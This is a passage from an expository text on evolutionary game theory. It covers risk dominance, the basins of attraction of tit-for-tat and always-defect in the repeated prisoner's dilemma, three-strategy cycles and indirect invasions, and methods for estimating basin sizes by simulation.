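This is the condition of risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988 for two players who must settle on one of two equilibria. Their definition compares what the players would lose by deviating. If both are expected to play A, either player would lose h_A by switching to B. The product of the two players' losses is h_A² at the A equilibrium and h_B² at the B equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Since h_A and h_B are both positive, A has the larger product when h_A is greater than h_B, which is the same condition as before. Sigmund uses the simpler definition for symmetric games, in which the risk-dominant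 strategy earns more against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy.

In risk dominance, the threshold x* also applies to a single player's beliefs about the partner. A player who believes that the partner will play A with probability p expects to earn more from A if p is above x*. The size of A's basin is therefore also the share of possible beliefs under which A is the better choice.

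For TFT against ALLD, the two differences are δb − c and (1 − δ)c. The first is larger if δb − c > c − δc, which gives

δ > 2c/(b + c).

Counted in rounds, TFT comes out ahead in a population split in half if the game lasts more than (b + c)/(b − c) rounds on average. With c = 1, the bounds are:

| Benefit b | ALLD dominates up to δ = c/b | TFT has the larger basin above δ = 2c/(b + c) | Expected rounds at the second bound |
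|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.2 |

If δ lies between the two bounds, TFT is evolutionarily stable against ALLD, but ALLD has the larger basin and so the relative advantage. Errors raise both bounds slightly because δ(1 − 2ε) replaces δ. For b = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound above which TFT has the larger basin rises from 0.67 to 0.68.

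### Rare random shocks

Under the replicator equation, a population never leaves the basin where it starts. If players occasionally change strategy at random, the population can cross from one basin to the other. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) analyzed a finite population in which the more successful strategy spreads and mutations can occur in every period. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year.

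In a population of 100 players with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, TFT earns more than ALLD once more than a third of the players use it. If mutations are rare, nearly everyone plays the same strategy most of the time. Moving from ALLD to TFT requires roughly 34 players to switch at about the same time, after which selection completes the change. Moving back requires roughly 67 to switch. If each player mutates independently with a small probability μ, the two events have probabilities roughly proportional to μ³⁴ and μ⁶⁷. The second is about μ³³ times the first, and this ratio approaches zero as mutations become rarer. In the long run, the population therefore spends almost all of its time at TFT.

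A population of N players needs about Nx* mutations to reach A and about N(1 − x*) to leave it, so the strategy with the larger basin is easier to reach and harder to leave. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run probability of finding the population near it does not approach zero as mutations become rarer. In symmetric games with two strategies, each a strict Nash equilibrium, Mailath and colleagues found that the process selects the risk-dominant one.

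This argument needs no assumption about the starting mix, because the population eventually leaves any state. It also makes the 50% line important, because as mutations become rare, a large enough population spends nearly all of its time in the larger basin over the long run, even if that basin is only slightly larger.

However, the long run can be extremely long. If μ is 1%, the chance that at least 34 of 100 defectors switch in the same period is about 3 × 10⁻⁴², so over any realistic time the population stays where it started, and the starting mix still matters.

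The result also depends on equal mutation rates in both populations, because a strategy with a smaller basin can still prevail if its players mutate rarely enough. In the example, leaving ALLD takes half as many mutations as leaving TFT. ALLD would still prevail in the long run if defectors mutated at less than roughly the square of the rate for TFT players, for instance at 0.005% when TFT players mutate at 1%.

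### When the new strategy starts out rare

A strategy that arises by mutation or invention starts with a share close to zero, which is below TFT's threshold against ALLD unless games are very long. With b = 2 and c = 1, TFT can spread from a 1% share only if δ is above 0.99.

For a rare strategy, the threshold matters mainly because it determines how much help the strategy needs from some other process. In a small population, chance can provide that help, although the relevant test there is often whether the threshold is below one third, rather than one half. Help can also come from players meeting others with the same strategy more often than under random matching. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes this correlation by a number e between 0 and 1. A player whose strategy has share x meets a partner with the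 same strategy with probability x + e(1 − x) instead of x.

Applied to TFT against ALLD, the formula shows how little clustering is sometimes enough. A very rare TFT player meets another one with probability e and earns

e(b − c) − (1 − e)(1 − δ)c,

while defectors, who meet almost only each other, earn nothing. TFT grows if this amount is positive. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is positive for e above 9% at δ = 0.9 and above 20% at δ = 0.75. Beyond these values, the threshold disappears and TFT takes over from every mixed start. ALLD's basin of 11% at δ = 0.9, calculated under random matching, can therefore vanish when matching changes slightly.

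### Larger basins and lower payoffs

The strategy with the larger basin may leave the population worse off. When b = 1.5, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, TFT earns 0.125 more per round than ALLD against TFT, and ALLD earns 0.25 more than TFT against ALLD. TFT therefore spreads only if its initial share is above two thirds, and ALLD's basin covers two thirds of the line. But everyone earns 0.5 per round in an all-TFT population and nothing in an all-ALLD population. If 60% of players start with TFT, they earn 0.2 while defectors earn 0.225, so ALLD spreads and the average payoff falls from 0.21 towards zero.

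An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium and some player more. TFT is payoff-dominant against ALLD whenever both are stable, but it is risk-dominant only above δ = 2c/(b + c). Sigmund shows how far the two criteria can differ with a game between two strategies, A and B. A earns 2 against itself and −1,000 against B, while B earns 1 against itself and 0 against A. Two players who trust each other should choose A, but a player with even slight doubt about the partner is safer with B, which has a basin of 99.8%.

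Harsanyi and Selten originally gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players would agree on the equilibrium that pays both more. Harsanyi abandoned this view in 1995 in favor of risk dominance. Players in an evolving population have no opportunity to agree on an equilibrium. Sigmund also points out that payoff dominance does not affect the replicator equation. Suppose that anyone who meets a defector receives a bonus of 1 per round, whatever their own strategy. In the example with b = 1.5, the all-ALLD population would then earn 1 per round and become the better-paid one, but neither basin would change size.

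### A bare majority

The 50% criterion has the same weakness as evolutionary stability, because it turns a measurement into a yes-or-no test. With b = 2 and c = 1, TFT's basin against ALLD is 51% at δ = 0.671 and 99% at δ = 0.99. TFT passes the test in both cases, although the first game lasts about three rounds on average and the second lasts a hundred. The first result is also fragile, because raising the cost of helping from 1 to 1.02 shrinks the basin from 51% to 49% and gives ALLD the relative advantage. The same change hardly affects the 99% basin.

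Whether it matters that a basin exceeds 50% depends on the argument for using basins. For a random start or an invasion, the basin's size itself matters, so a basin of 51% is barely better than one of 49%. Crossing 50% is decisive only in the argument from rare mutations, and then only over periods that may be too long to observe.

### Can basin size explain behavior?

Philosophers of biology have debated whether a large basin helps to explain why a behavior exists. Much of the debate concerns a bargaining game from Skyrms's 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. Two players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. They get what they demand if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, and nothing otherwise. Under the replicator equation, the population can end up with everyone demanding half, or with half the players demanding a third and the other half demanding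 two thirds. In the mixed population, everyone gets only a third of a cake on average, because players who demand two thirds get nothing when they meet each other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skyrms found that fair division evolved from about 62% of random starts in a version with ten slices. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) question whether such a majority explains anything. They argue that basin size is a probability only if all starts are equally likely, and that even then the explanation is "statistical at best". The philosopher Carl Hempel accepted statistical explanations if the outcome had a probability above one half, but the three doubt that this is enough. Ideally, they would want a proof that fair division evolves with probability 1.

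With correlation set at e = 0.2 in Skyrms's model, the modest-greedy mixture loses its basin, and every start that includes some fair players leads to fair division. D'Arms and colleagues object that only fair players, who demand half, gain from meeting their own kind. Modest players get a third whomever they meet, and greedy players do better by avoiding each other. In simulations where only fair players sought out their own kind, the basin of the modest-greedy mixture reappeared. It grew by about 67% when greedy players also avoided one another, and by a further 13% when being selective reduced a player's payoff.

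Skyrms replies that the claim was modest from the start. If an equilibrium is only locally stable, the model shows how the behavior could have evolved. If every mixed starting population evolves to the equilibrium, the starting proportions do not matter, and the model comes close to showing why the behavior had to evolve. Skyrms concedes that fair division without correlation falls well short of this, because the rival equilibrium's basin is too large to neglect. He also concedes that the assumed correlation needs independent support.

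Skyrms also answers the objection that the models depend on one particular equation. Any population in which more than 70% demand half will evolve to fair division under any dynamics that lets the best-earning strategy grow. The argument is even stronger for a bistable pair such as TFT and ALLD. The boundary between their basins is the point at which both earn the same, so it is the same under any rule by which the better-earning strategy always grows, and the rule affects only the speed. Changing who meets whom is a greater threat to the result, because it changes the payoffs.

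A model also has to fit the situation it is supposed to explain. Axelrod cited the First World War, in which soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill except in retaliation, as an example of TFT in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. D'Arms and colleagues doubt the comparison, because soldiers had no obvious gain from shooting first. If they had nothing to gain, they were not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the size of TFT's basin in that game does not help explain their restraint.

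The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more general objection. How a behavior arose is a question about history, and a modeler can produce nearly any result by adjusting the dynamics and the initial conditions. Evidence for the chosen assumptions must come from fields such as anthropology, which raises the question of what the model adds. D'Arms and colleagues allow the defense that some outcomes follow from many different histories, so the historical details matter little and a model that omits them can still explain the outcome. A basin that covers most initial conditions would support this defense only if it stayed large under many plausible assumptions.

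Huttegger and Zollman use basin size mainly to test explanations that rely on stability alone. Their main example is a game in which a chick can beg its parent for food, and the parent cannot see whether the chick is needy. Honest begging is stable if begging harms the chick enough that only a needy chick gains from it overall. Biologists have long used this result to explain why animals signal honestly when their interests conflict. But populations can also remain in states in which the parent learns nothing from whether the chick begs. In some of the cases Huttegger and Zollman studied, less than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest signaling, although it was the game's only evolutionarily stable outcome.

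They still recommend that biologists use stability analysis, which is simpler and shows what can last once it exists, but together with a model of the dynamics. In the begging game, the same cost that keeps signaling stable also makes it hard to evolve, and they take this as a reason to doubt that the cost explains why animals signal.

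## What changes when a third strategy is present?

A threshold share between two strategies holds only while nobody plays a third. In the infinitely repeated game with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, TFT needs only 2% of the population to drive out ALLD, so its basin covers 98% of the line between them. If some players use ALLC, TFT never takes over, whatever the starting mix. ALLD keeps a small basin, and from nearly all other mixes the shares of the three strategies cycle forever.

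### How to read a triangle plot

In the triangle of three-strategy mixes, a point's distance from a side shows the share of the strategy at the opposite corner (SIUE's teaching page *Ternary Plots*). If TFT is at the top, a population with 50% TFT lies halfway up, and all mixes with the same share of TFT lie on one horizontal line. The center represents equal shares of all three strategies.

On each edge, one strategy is absent and stays absent, so the other two behave as they do in their pairwise game. In the example, the population moves towards ALLD along the bottom edge, between ALLC and ALLD. The edge between TFT and ALLD has a threshold at 2% TFT, and the edge between TFT and ALLC has a stable mixture, also at 2% TFT.

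A mixture that is stable on its edge may still be invaded by the third strategy. In the stable mixture of TFT and ALLC everyone earns 0.99, but a rare ALLD player would earn 1.93, so the population leaves the edge as soon as a few defectors appear. A point like this, which attracts the population along some directions and repels it along others, is called a saddle.

Inside the triangle, the population can rest only where all three strategies earn the same payoff. There is usually at most one such point. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, proved that if there are two, every point on the straight line through them is a rest point too. Most plots mark stable rest points with filled dots and unstable ones with empty dots.

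In a triangle, two basins meet along a curve instead of at a single threshold point, as they do on a line. The curve is typically a path that leads into a saddle. A basin's size is the fraction of the triangle's area on its side of the curve.

### Which long-run patterns three strategies allow

Zeeman's 1980 paper also contains the first systematic list of patterns. It has 19 entries, counting a pattern and its exact reverse as one, and covers only robust patterns, which survive any small enough change in the payoffs. Five have a stable rest point inside the triangle, four have a saddle there, and ten have no interior rest point. Zeeman could not fully prove that the list was complete. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) state in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that it is, and that there are 33 robust patterns if reverses are counted separately.

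Bomze (1983), in *Lotka-Volterra equation and replicator dynamics*, added the patterns that depend on exact ties between payoffs, bringing the total to 47. In a second paper in 1995, Bomze corrected an error in the first and raised the total to 49. The patterns that involve ties matter for repeated games, where exact ties are common.

If there is no interior rest point, every population converges to the boundary of the triangle, where at least one strategy is absent. If there is one, it may attract every mix that contains all three strategies, or some of these mixes may lead to other outcomes. Zeeman constructed a game in which an equal mixture of the three strategies and one of the corners are both stable, each with its own basin. The mixture is not evolutionarily stable, because if it were, it would attract the whole interior. A search for evolutionarily stable states would therefore find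 the corner but miss the mixture.

Three strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose each strategy earns nothing against itself, gains a fixed amount against the strategy it beats and loses a fixed amount to the one that beats it. If the gain is larger than the loss, the population spirals inwards to a stable mixture. If the loss is larger, it spirals outwards and spends longer and longer near each corner before moving to the next. If they are equal, it circles forever on a closed loop determined by its starting point.

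Closed loops occur only in this kind of exact balance. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that three strategies never produce a limit cycle, an isolated loop that nearby populations approach. With four strategies, limit cycles are possible, and simulations also show chaotic motion.

### ALLC, ALLD and TFT with errors

Let x, a and d be the shares of TFT, ALLC and ALLD. The payoff table for infinitely many rounds, with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, gives the following differences in average payoff:

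- TFT's lead over ALLC is 0.0098a + 0.9702d − 0.4704x.
- TFT's lead over ALLD is 0.4704x − 0.9702a − 0.0098d.
- ALLD's lead over ALLC is 0.98 − 1.9208x.

The number 0.4704 appears twice with opposite signs because two TFT players who feud earn 0.5 each, halfway between what ALLD and ALLC earn against TFT. A larger share of TFT therefore helps TFT against ALLD as much as it hurts TFT against ALLC.

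TFT's lead over the population average is a times its lead over ALLC plus d times its lead over ALLD. The terms with 0.9702 cancel, and the rest simplifies to

f_TFT − f̄ = h(x)(d − a), with h(x) = 0.4704x − 0.0098(1 − x).

The factor h(x) is TFT's lead over ALLD in a population of only these two strategies, and it is zero at TFT's threshold share of 2%. At that share TFT neither grows nor declines, whatever the proportions of ALLC and ALLD. A population that starts on the horizontal line at 2% TFT therefore stays on it, and no population can cross it. For other values of b, c and ε, the line lies at 2cε/((b − c)(1 − 2ε)).

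ALLD earns more than ALLC if x is below 0.98/1.9208, or 51%, and less if x is above it. Together, the two rules determine the direction of change everywhere in the triangle:

| Share of TFT | More ALLD than ALLC | More ALLC than ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 51%** | TFT rises, ALLC gains on ALLD | TFT falls, ALLC gains on ALLD |
| **2% to 51%** | TFT rises, ALLD gains on ALLC | TFT falls, ALLD gains on ALLC |
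| **Below 2%** | TFT falls, ALLD gains on ALLC | TFT rises (but stays below 2%), ALLD gains on ALLC |

Below the line, ALLD always gains on ALLC and eventually outnumbers it. TFT then declines as well, and ALLD takes over. Above the line, the population cycles. ALLD is common at first, which favors TFT. Once TFT is common, ALLC does better because it avoids repeated retaliation. As ALLC replaces TFT, ALLD has more players to exploit and increases again.

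This cycle surrounds a rest point where ALLC and ALLD are equally common and earn the same payoff. TFT's share there is c/(b(1 − 2ε)), which is 51% in the example, and the other two strategies have 24.5% each.

The population circles this point without spiralling in or out, because of a symmetry that Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017) discovered in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*. Swapping the shares of ALLC and ALLD along any path through the triangle and running time backwards also gives a valid path. Suppose a population starts with equal shares of ALLC and ALLD and travels through the half of the triangle where ALLD is more common until the two shares are equal again. The mirror image of this path, run backwards, leads through the other half to the starting point, so the two paths form a closed loop.

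The loops differ greatly in size. A population of 50% TFT, 20% ALLC and 30% ALLD starts near the rest point, and its share of TFT varies between 46% and 56%. Loops of this size take about 26 units of time. A population of 10% TFT, 60% ALLC and 30% ALLD follows a loop where TFT's share ranges from just under 10% to 99.97%. On this loop ALLC and ALLD each fall to about one player in ten million at some point, so in any population of ordinary size one of them would soon die out by chance. The average shares over time on both loops are the same as at the rest point. On average, players cooperate in half of all rounds and earn 0.5 per round, half of what they would earn if everyone always cooperated.

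ALLD's basin is the part of the triangle below the line, which covers 1 − (1 − 0.0204)², or about 4%, of the area. Pairwise basins do not determine what happens in a larger mix: TFT has a basin of 98% against ALLD alone, and ALLD has a basin of 100% against ALLC, but no strategy takes over when a population of all three starts in the other 96% of the triangle.

### How published analyses compare

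Baek and colleagues derive the same six rest points: the three corners, the two mixtures on the edges and the one in the interior. Sigmund instead derives the same line and loops from a quantity that stays constant along every path. In the notation used here, that quantity is (ad)^ε (x − x*)^(1 − 2ε) / x, where x* is the height of the line.

Baek and colleagues also solved the equation numerically for b = 1 and ε = 0.01, starting from every mix in which each share is a positive multiple of 10%. Up to a cost of about 0.8, every start led to cycles around the interior point. At higher costs, some starts led to ALLD instead. The formula for the line suggests that this change appears near c = 0.8 because the grid was coarse. The lowest share of TFT in the grid was 10%, and the line rises above 10% only when c exceeds 0.83. ALLD has a basin at lower costs too (16% of the triangle at c = 0.8),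 but it contained none of the starting points. Baek and colleagues suspected that some basins were too small for their grid.

The loops also exist in games with a finite expected length, although the symmetry between ALLC and ALLD is lost. Sigmund's general formulas give these results for b = 2 and c = 1:

| Game | ALLD's basin against TFT alone | ALLD's basin with all three | Average shares of TFT, ALLC and ALLD on the loops |
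|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many rounds, ε = 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 51%, 24.5%, 24.5% |
| Ten rounds on average, ε = 0.01 | 13% | 25% | 57%, 40%, 3% |
| Ten rounds on average, no errors | 11% | 21% | no loops: ALLD dies out |

In the ten-round game with errors, ALLD wins from six times as many starting mixes as in the infinite game. When it does not win, its average share is only 3%, compared with 24.5% in the infinite game. Comparing basins alone would miss this lower share and make the shorter game look simply better for defectors.

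The outcome is quite different in Sigmund's variant, where only intended donations can fail. In the infinite game, TFT then earns nothing against itself, and cooperation disappears in the long run.

### A small cost removes the loops

Because the loops depend on an exact balance, small additions to the model can destroy them. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) studied ALLC, ALLD and TFT in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma without errors, using Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs alone, almost every population ends up cooperating, in a mixture of TFT and ALLC. They then subtracted a small amount from TFT's payoff, because TFT players have to keep track of their partner's moves. However small this amount was, ALLD took over. ALLC earns more than TFT in any mixture of the two and replaces it, and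 ALLD then replaces ALLC.

A cost has the same final effect in the donation game with errors, but takes longer to produce it. If TFT players pay an extra 0.001 per round, the closed loops become spirals that widen until the population crosses into ALLD's basin. Near the rest point, a spiral takes about 2,700 units of time, or roughly 100 circuits, to double in width. ALLD's basin grows from 4% to almost the whole triangle. TFT's basin against ALLD alone hardly changes and still rounds to 98%, so the pairwise comparison does not reveal this growth.

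Baek and colleagues show that rare mutation among the strategies turns the loops into inward spirals, so the interior rest point becomes stable.

A suitable fourth strategy can also end the cycling. *Reactive Strategies* (2014) examines versions of ALLC, ALLD and TFT with a 10% error rate and again finds closed loops around a rest point. It then adds generous TFT, which cooperates with probability 0.3 after a defection. About 82% of starting mixes now settle at 87% generous TFT and 13% ALLC, whereas TFT could not gain a large basin for itself. In the remaining mixes, ALLD takes over.

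### Indirect invasion

Without errors, every mixture of TFT and ALLC is a rest point, but how well it withstands defectors depends on its share of TFT. Sigmund identifies two critical shares. For b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the lower is 11%, which is TFT's threshold against ALLD, and the upper, c/(δb), is 56%.

If a few defectors enter a mixture of TFT and ALLC with more than 56% TFT, they earn less than the others and disappear. Below 11% TFT, they take over. Between these shares, they spread by exploiting ALLC players, then die out once few of those players are left and they face mostly TFT. Sigmund calls these temporary gains "Pyrrhic victories". In a population of 30% TFT, 69% ALLC and 1% ALLD, for example, the defectors grow to 34% and then die out, leaving 89% TFT and 11% ALLC.

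A failed attack of this kind leaves the population better protected than before. Between attacks, the replicator equation does not restore the mixture of TFT and ALLC after a disturbance, so in a real population small random changes will shift it in either direction. Sigmund concludes that cooperation is safe only if defectors try to invade often enough. If they stay away for long, the share of TFT may drift below 11%, in which case the next attack succeeds.

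This sequence is an indirect invasion. ALLD cannot invade a population of TFT players directly, but ALLC does just as well as TFT there, so it can spread by chance, and ALLD can invade once ALLC is common enough. The economist Matthijs van Veelen used the term in a 2006 working paper, and his *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) made it the basis of a new stability concept. A neutrally stable strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no equally successful mutant gives a further mutant an advantage. This condition is stricter than neutral stability but less strict than evolutionary stability.

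Van Veelen introduced robustness against indirect invasions because the older concepts are of little use in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where no strategy is evolutionarily stable and infinitely many are neutrally stable. The new concept turned out to be too strict as well. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be indirectly invaded.

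A cooperative strategy must punish defection to keep defectors out, but among cooperators there is never any defection to punish. A mutant that cooperates but never punishes therefore does equally well, and if it becomes common enough, defectors can exploit it.

A similar sequence can occur in a population of defectors. Suspicious TFT defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so among ALLD players it always defects and earns the same as they do. If it replaces ALLD by chance, a mutant that starts by cooperating can spread. Even an ALLC player would earn δb − c per round against suspicious TFT, which is 0.8 for b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, whereas suspicious TFT players earn nothing against each other.

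García and van Veelen infer in their 2018 paper that no strategy, however sophisticated, can win the repeated prisoner's dilemma for good. In their simulations, populations move from one equilibrium to the next, and cooperation rises and collapses as they do. The average level of cooperation then depends largely on which mutants arise and how often.

Indirect invasion requires an exact tie in payoffs, and a small cost for complicated strategies would break that tie. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) analyzes such costs and finds that ALLD is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Indirect invasions still matter if the costs are small enough, because a nearly neutral mutant can also spread by chance.

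### When players can leave their partners

The size of ALLD's basin affects how easily an indirect invasion succeeds. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, use this effect to compare two ways of punishing defectors. In their model, a player can end the relationship after any round and is then randomly matched with another single player. Players don't know how a new partner has behaved before.

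The option to leave rules out strategies that cooperate from the first round, because a mutant could defect once, leave and repeat this with the next partner. Graser and colleagues therefore consider strategies that defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. If the partner defects after the first round, the strategy they call g₁ defects for ever, like Grim, while the one they call c₁ leaves. A third strategy, dC, also defects once but then cooperates unconditionally. In a population of g₁ or c₁ players, it does as well as they do, so it can become common enough for ALLD to invade, just as ALLC can in a population of TFT players.

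For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, they plot one triangle with g₁, dC and ALLD and another with c₁, dC and ALLD. In the first triangle, no player earns anything in the opening round, and from then on the three strategies play like TFT, ALLC and ALLD without errors. The threshold share of g₁ against ALLD is therefore 12.5%, and ALLD's basin covers 1 − 0.875², or 23%, of the triangle. ALLD's basin is smaller in the second triangle.

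On the edge between c₁ and ALLD, the model's matching rules imply a threshold share of c₁ of only about 5%. Players who use c₁ stay with each other and leave defectors, so at the threshold they spend 24% of their rounds with one another despite making up only 5% of the population. Their payoffs therefore depend on who stays with whom, and not only on population shares as under random matching.

Leaving is nevertheless the weaker deterrent when defectors are rare. A lone ALLD player among g₁ players gains b once per relationship and is then stuck with a partner who defects, earning an average of 0.48 per round. Among c₁ players, it soon finds a new partner to exploit and earns 1.33. Residents earn 1.6 in both cases, so ALLD cannot directly invade either population. Although c₁ has a much smaller lead over rare defectors, it has the larger basin, so a strategy's lead over a rare invader does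 not determine the size of its basin.

How much the basin matters for an indirect invasion depends on timing. If dC has replaced all the residents before the first ALLD player appears, the second step is the same whether the residents were c₁ or g₁, and ALLD is equally likely to succeed. If ALLD arrives while dC is still spreading, the population is inside the triangle, and the outcome depends on whether it has already entered ALLD's basin. With c₁ as the resident strategy, dC has to spread further before the population enters that basin. A failed attack also removes more dC players than it would with g₁, which leaves the population further from ALLD's basin.

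Graser and colleagues also put c₁ and g₁ into one triangle with ALLD. There, g₁ earns more than c₁ only if ALLD is very common, because a player who leaves one defector is then likely to meet another. They prove that the region where g₁ earns more lies entirely inside ALLD's basin for all values of b and δ. In every population where cooperation eventually prevails, players who leave defectors therefore earn more than players who stay and punish them.

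They also simulated populations of 100 with a much wider range of strategies. Over benefits from 1 to 6 and continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95, average cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave. They caution that the exact figure depends on the range of benefits chosen. Cooperation was higher partly because strategies like c₁ have larger basins, and partly because populations of defectors break up sooner. A mutant that defects and leaves does as well as ALLD, and once it has spread, c₁ can invade.

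## How is a basin measured among many strategies, and what does the number depend on?

The size of ALLD's basin among ALLC, ALLD and TFT can be calculated exactly because the basin's boundary is a straight line. In most games with three or more strategies, the boundaries are curved and have no known formula. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, cites Zhang and Hofbauer's remark that even the much narrower question of which basin contains the evenly mixed population probably has no simple answer in coordination games with three strategies.

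Researchers therefore choose many starting mixes, follow the replicator equation from each one, and count where the population ends up.

### Grids and random draws

In their study of the crowdsourcing dilemma, where three strategies were stable at once, Oishi and colleagues started the population from each of the 19,701 mixes in which every share was a positive multiple of 1/200. A strategy's basin size was the fraction of these starts from which everyone ended up using it.

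A grid of starting points works well for three strategies, but its size grows quickly as strategies are added. At the same spacing, five strategies require about 63 million starting points and ten require more than 10¹⁵. A coarser grid needs fewer points but can miss a whole basin, as happened with Baek and colleagues' grid in steps of 10%.

Random draws avoid this growth. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, describe the procedure in four steps:

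1. Draw N starting states at random.
2. Follow the equation from each until it is clear where the system is heading.
3. Count the number M that reach the outcome of interest.
4. Take M/N as the estimate of the basin size.

"At random" usually means that regions of equal size in the simplex are equally likely. To draw such a mix, one generates an independent exponential random number for each strategy and divides each number by their sum. For example, the draws 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5 sum to 2 and give shares of 15%, 60% and 25%. Mixes drawn this way follow a flat Dirichlet distribution.

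Dividing uniform random numbers by their sum favors balanced mixes of strategies. For TFT and ALLD with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this method would put ALLD's basin at about 6%, when its true size is 11%.

### Sampling error and misjudged outcomes

Each random start either reaches the outcome or does not, so the estimated basin size is a sample proportion. Its standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the true basin size and N is the number of starts.

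| Number of draws | Standard error, basin of 50% | Standard error, basin of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |

As Schultz and colleagues point out, this formula does not include the number of strategies. A set of 100 strategies needs no more draws than a set of three, although each run may take longer. Small basins need more draws if the relative error matters. With 1,000 draws, the error for a basin of 1% is almost a third of the basin's size.

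The formula wrongly gives an error of zero when all or none of the draws reach an outcome. Even with 1,000 draws, there is a 5% chance of missing a basin of 0.3%. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which estimated basins from 200 draws for each of 5,000 network nodes, uses the Agresti–Coull method for such cases. This method adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the count.

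A simulation's stopping rule can also affect the result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which applies the replicator equation to a population of computer programs, draws 1,000 starting points from the flat Dirichlet distribution and follows each to time 100,000. It counts a strategy as absent if its share is below one in a million, and as tied with the population average if its payoff is within one millionth of that average. It also applies these tests at time 50,000.

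A second check is useful because a very small share does not always mean extinction. On the large loop of ALLC, ALLD and TFT described earlier, ALLC falls to about one player in ten million and later recovers. A program that stopped when a share first fell below one in a million would record an outcome that the replicator equation never produces.

Rounding errors can push a simulated population that starts close to a basin boundary into the wrong basin. If the boundary is smooth, the fraction of starts at risk is proportional to the numerical error and usually negligible. Schultz and colleagues tested harder cases. For a driven pendulum with fractal basin boundaries, the outcome of some individual starts changed with the numerical precision, but the estimated basin sizes mostly stayed within one standard error. In another system, where every neighborhood of a point in one basin also contained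 pieces of the others, the estimates varied by up to 50%. They advise repeating the calculation at lower precision and comparing the change with the sampling error. This is a sensible check for games with four or more strategies, where the replicator equation can produce chaotic motion.

### What the payoffs alone can guarantee

Part of a basin can often be found without simulation. Suppose strategy A earns at least h more than every rival when the partner plays A, and at most L less than any rival when the partner plays anything else. If A's share is above L/(h + L), A earns more than every rival. Its share then grows, which keeps it ahead, so all these starts lie in A's basin.

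The guaranteed region shrinks quickly as the number of strategies grows. If h and L are equal, A needs a starting share of one half to be guaranteed to win. Such starts make up 50% of the line between two strategies, 25% of the triangle for three, and 3% of the simplex for six. The true basin may be much larger, since A can also win from starts where some rivals initially do better.

Hirota developed a sharper test for games between two populations, each with its own strategy shares. In one example, players can choose a coordinating action or play a version of rock–paper–scissors. The coordinating action starts at 10% in the first population and 96% in the second. Its share in the second population falls at first because so few partners in the first population coordinate. But it spreads in the first population fast enough to reverse this decline, and the test proves from the payoffs that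 both populations end up coordinating.

With two actions per player, Hirota's test can recover the entire basin in a coordination game. In random games, the share of the basin it certifies falls rapidly as the number of actions grows. The test can still shorten simulations, because a run can stop once the population enters the certified region. With four to six actions, the median time to reach the certified region was roughly 40% to 70% of the time to reach a simpler guaranteed region, depending on the version of the test.

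### Sequences that restart after a disagreement

For one family of repeated games, a formula limits the size of ALLD's basin however many strategies are present. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies players who each follow a fixed sequence of m actions and then repeat the last action forever. Two partners move along their sequences as long as their actions match. After the first round in which their actions differ, both go back to the beginning.

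With three steps there are eight sequences, from CCC to DDD, and DDD is the same as ALLD. With m steps there are 2ᵐ sequences, and a random start includes all of them.

Stable cooperation here must begin with some rounds of mutual defection, which Russell and colleagues call a "hazing period". If a strategy cooperated from the first round, a partner who started with D would gain b, the game would restart, and the partner would gain b again in every later round. Anyone who cheats after the hazing period has to go through it again.

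For b = 2 and c = 1, one round of hazing is too short to deter cheating. Two DCC players earn 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, but a player with DDC earns 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on against DCC. At δ = 0.9, cheating yields 0.95 per round, more than the 0.90 from cooperating. Two rounds of hazing are enough, because an ALLD player who meets DDC gains 2 only in every third round, or 0.60 per round, whereas two DDC players earn 0.81 each.

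The bound on ALLD's basin comes from comparing ALLD with its closest cooperative relative, the sequence that defects for m − 1 rounds and then cooperates. Russell and colleagues call this sequence the last-step cooperator, or LC. They write the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 0 for a player whose cooperation the partner exploits. Adding c to every payoff puts the donation game into this form without affecting the dynamics. Their key quantity then becomes

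φ = [(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ⁻¹) − c] / c.

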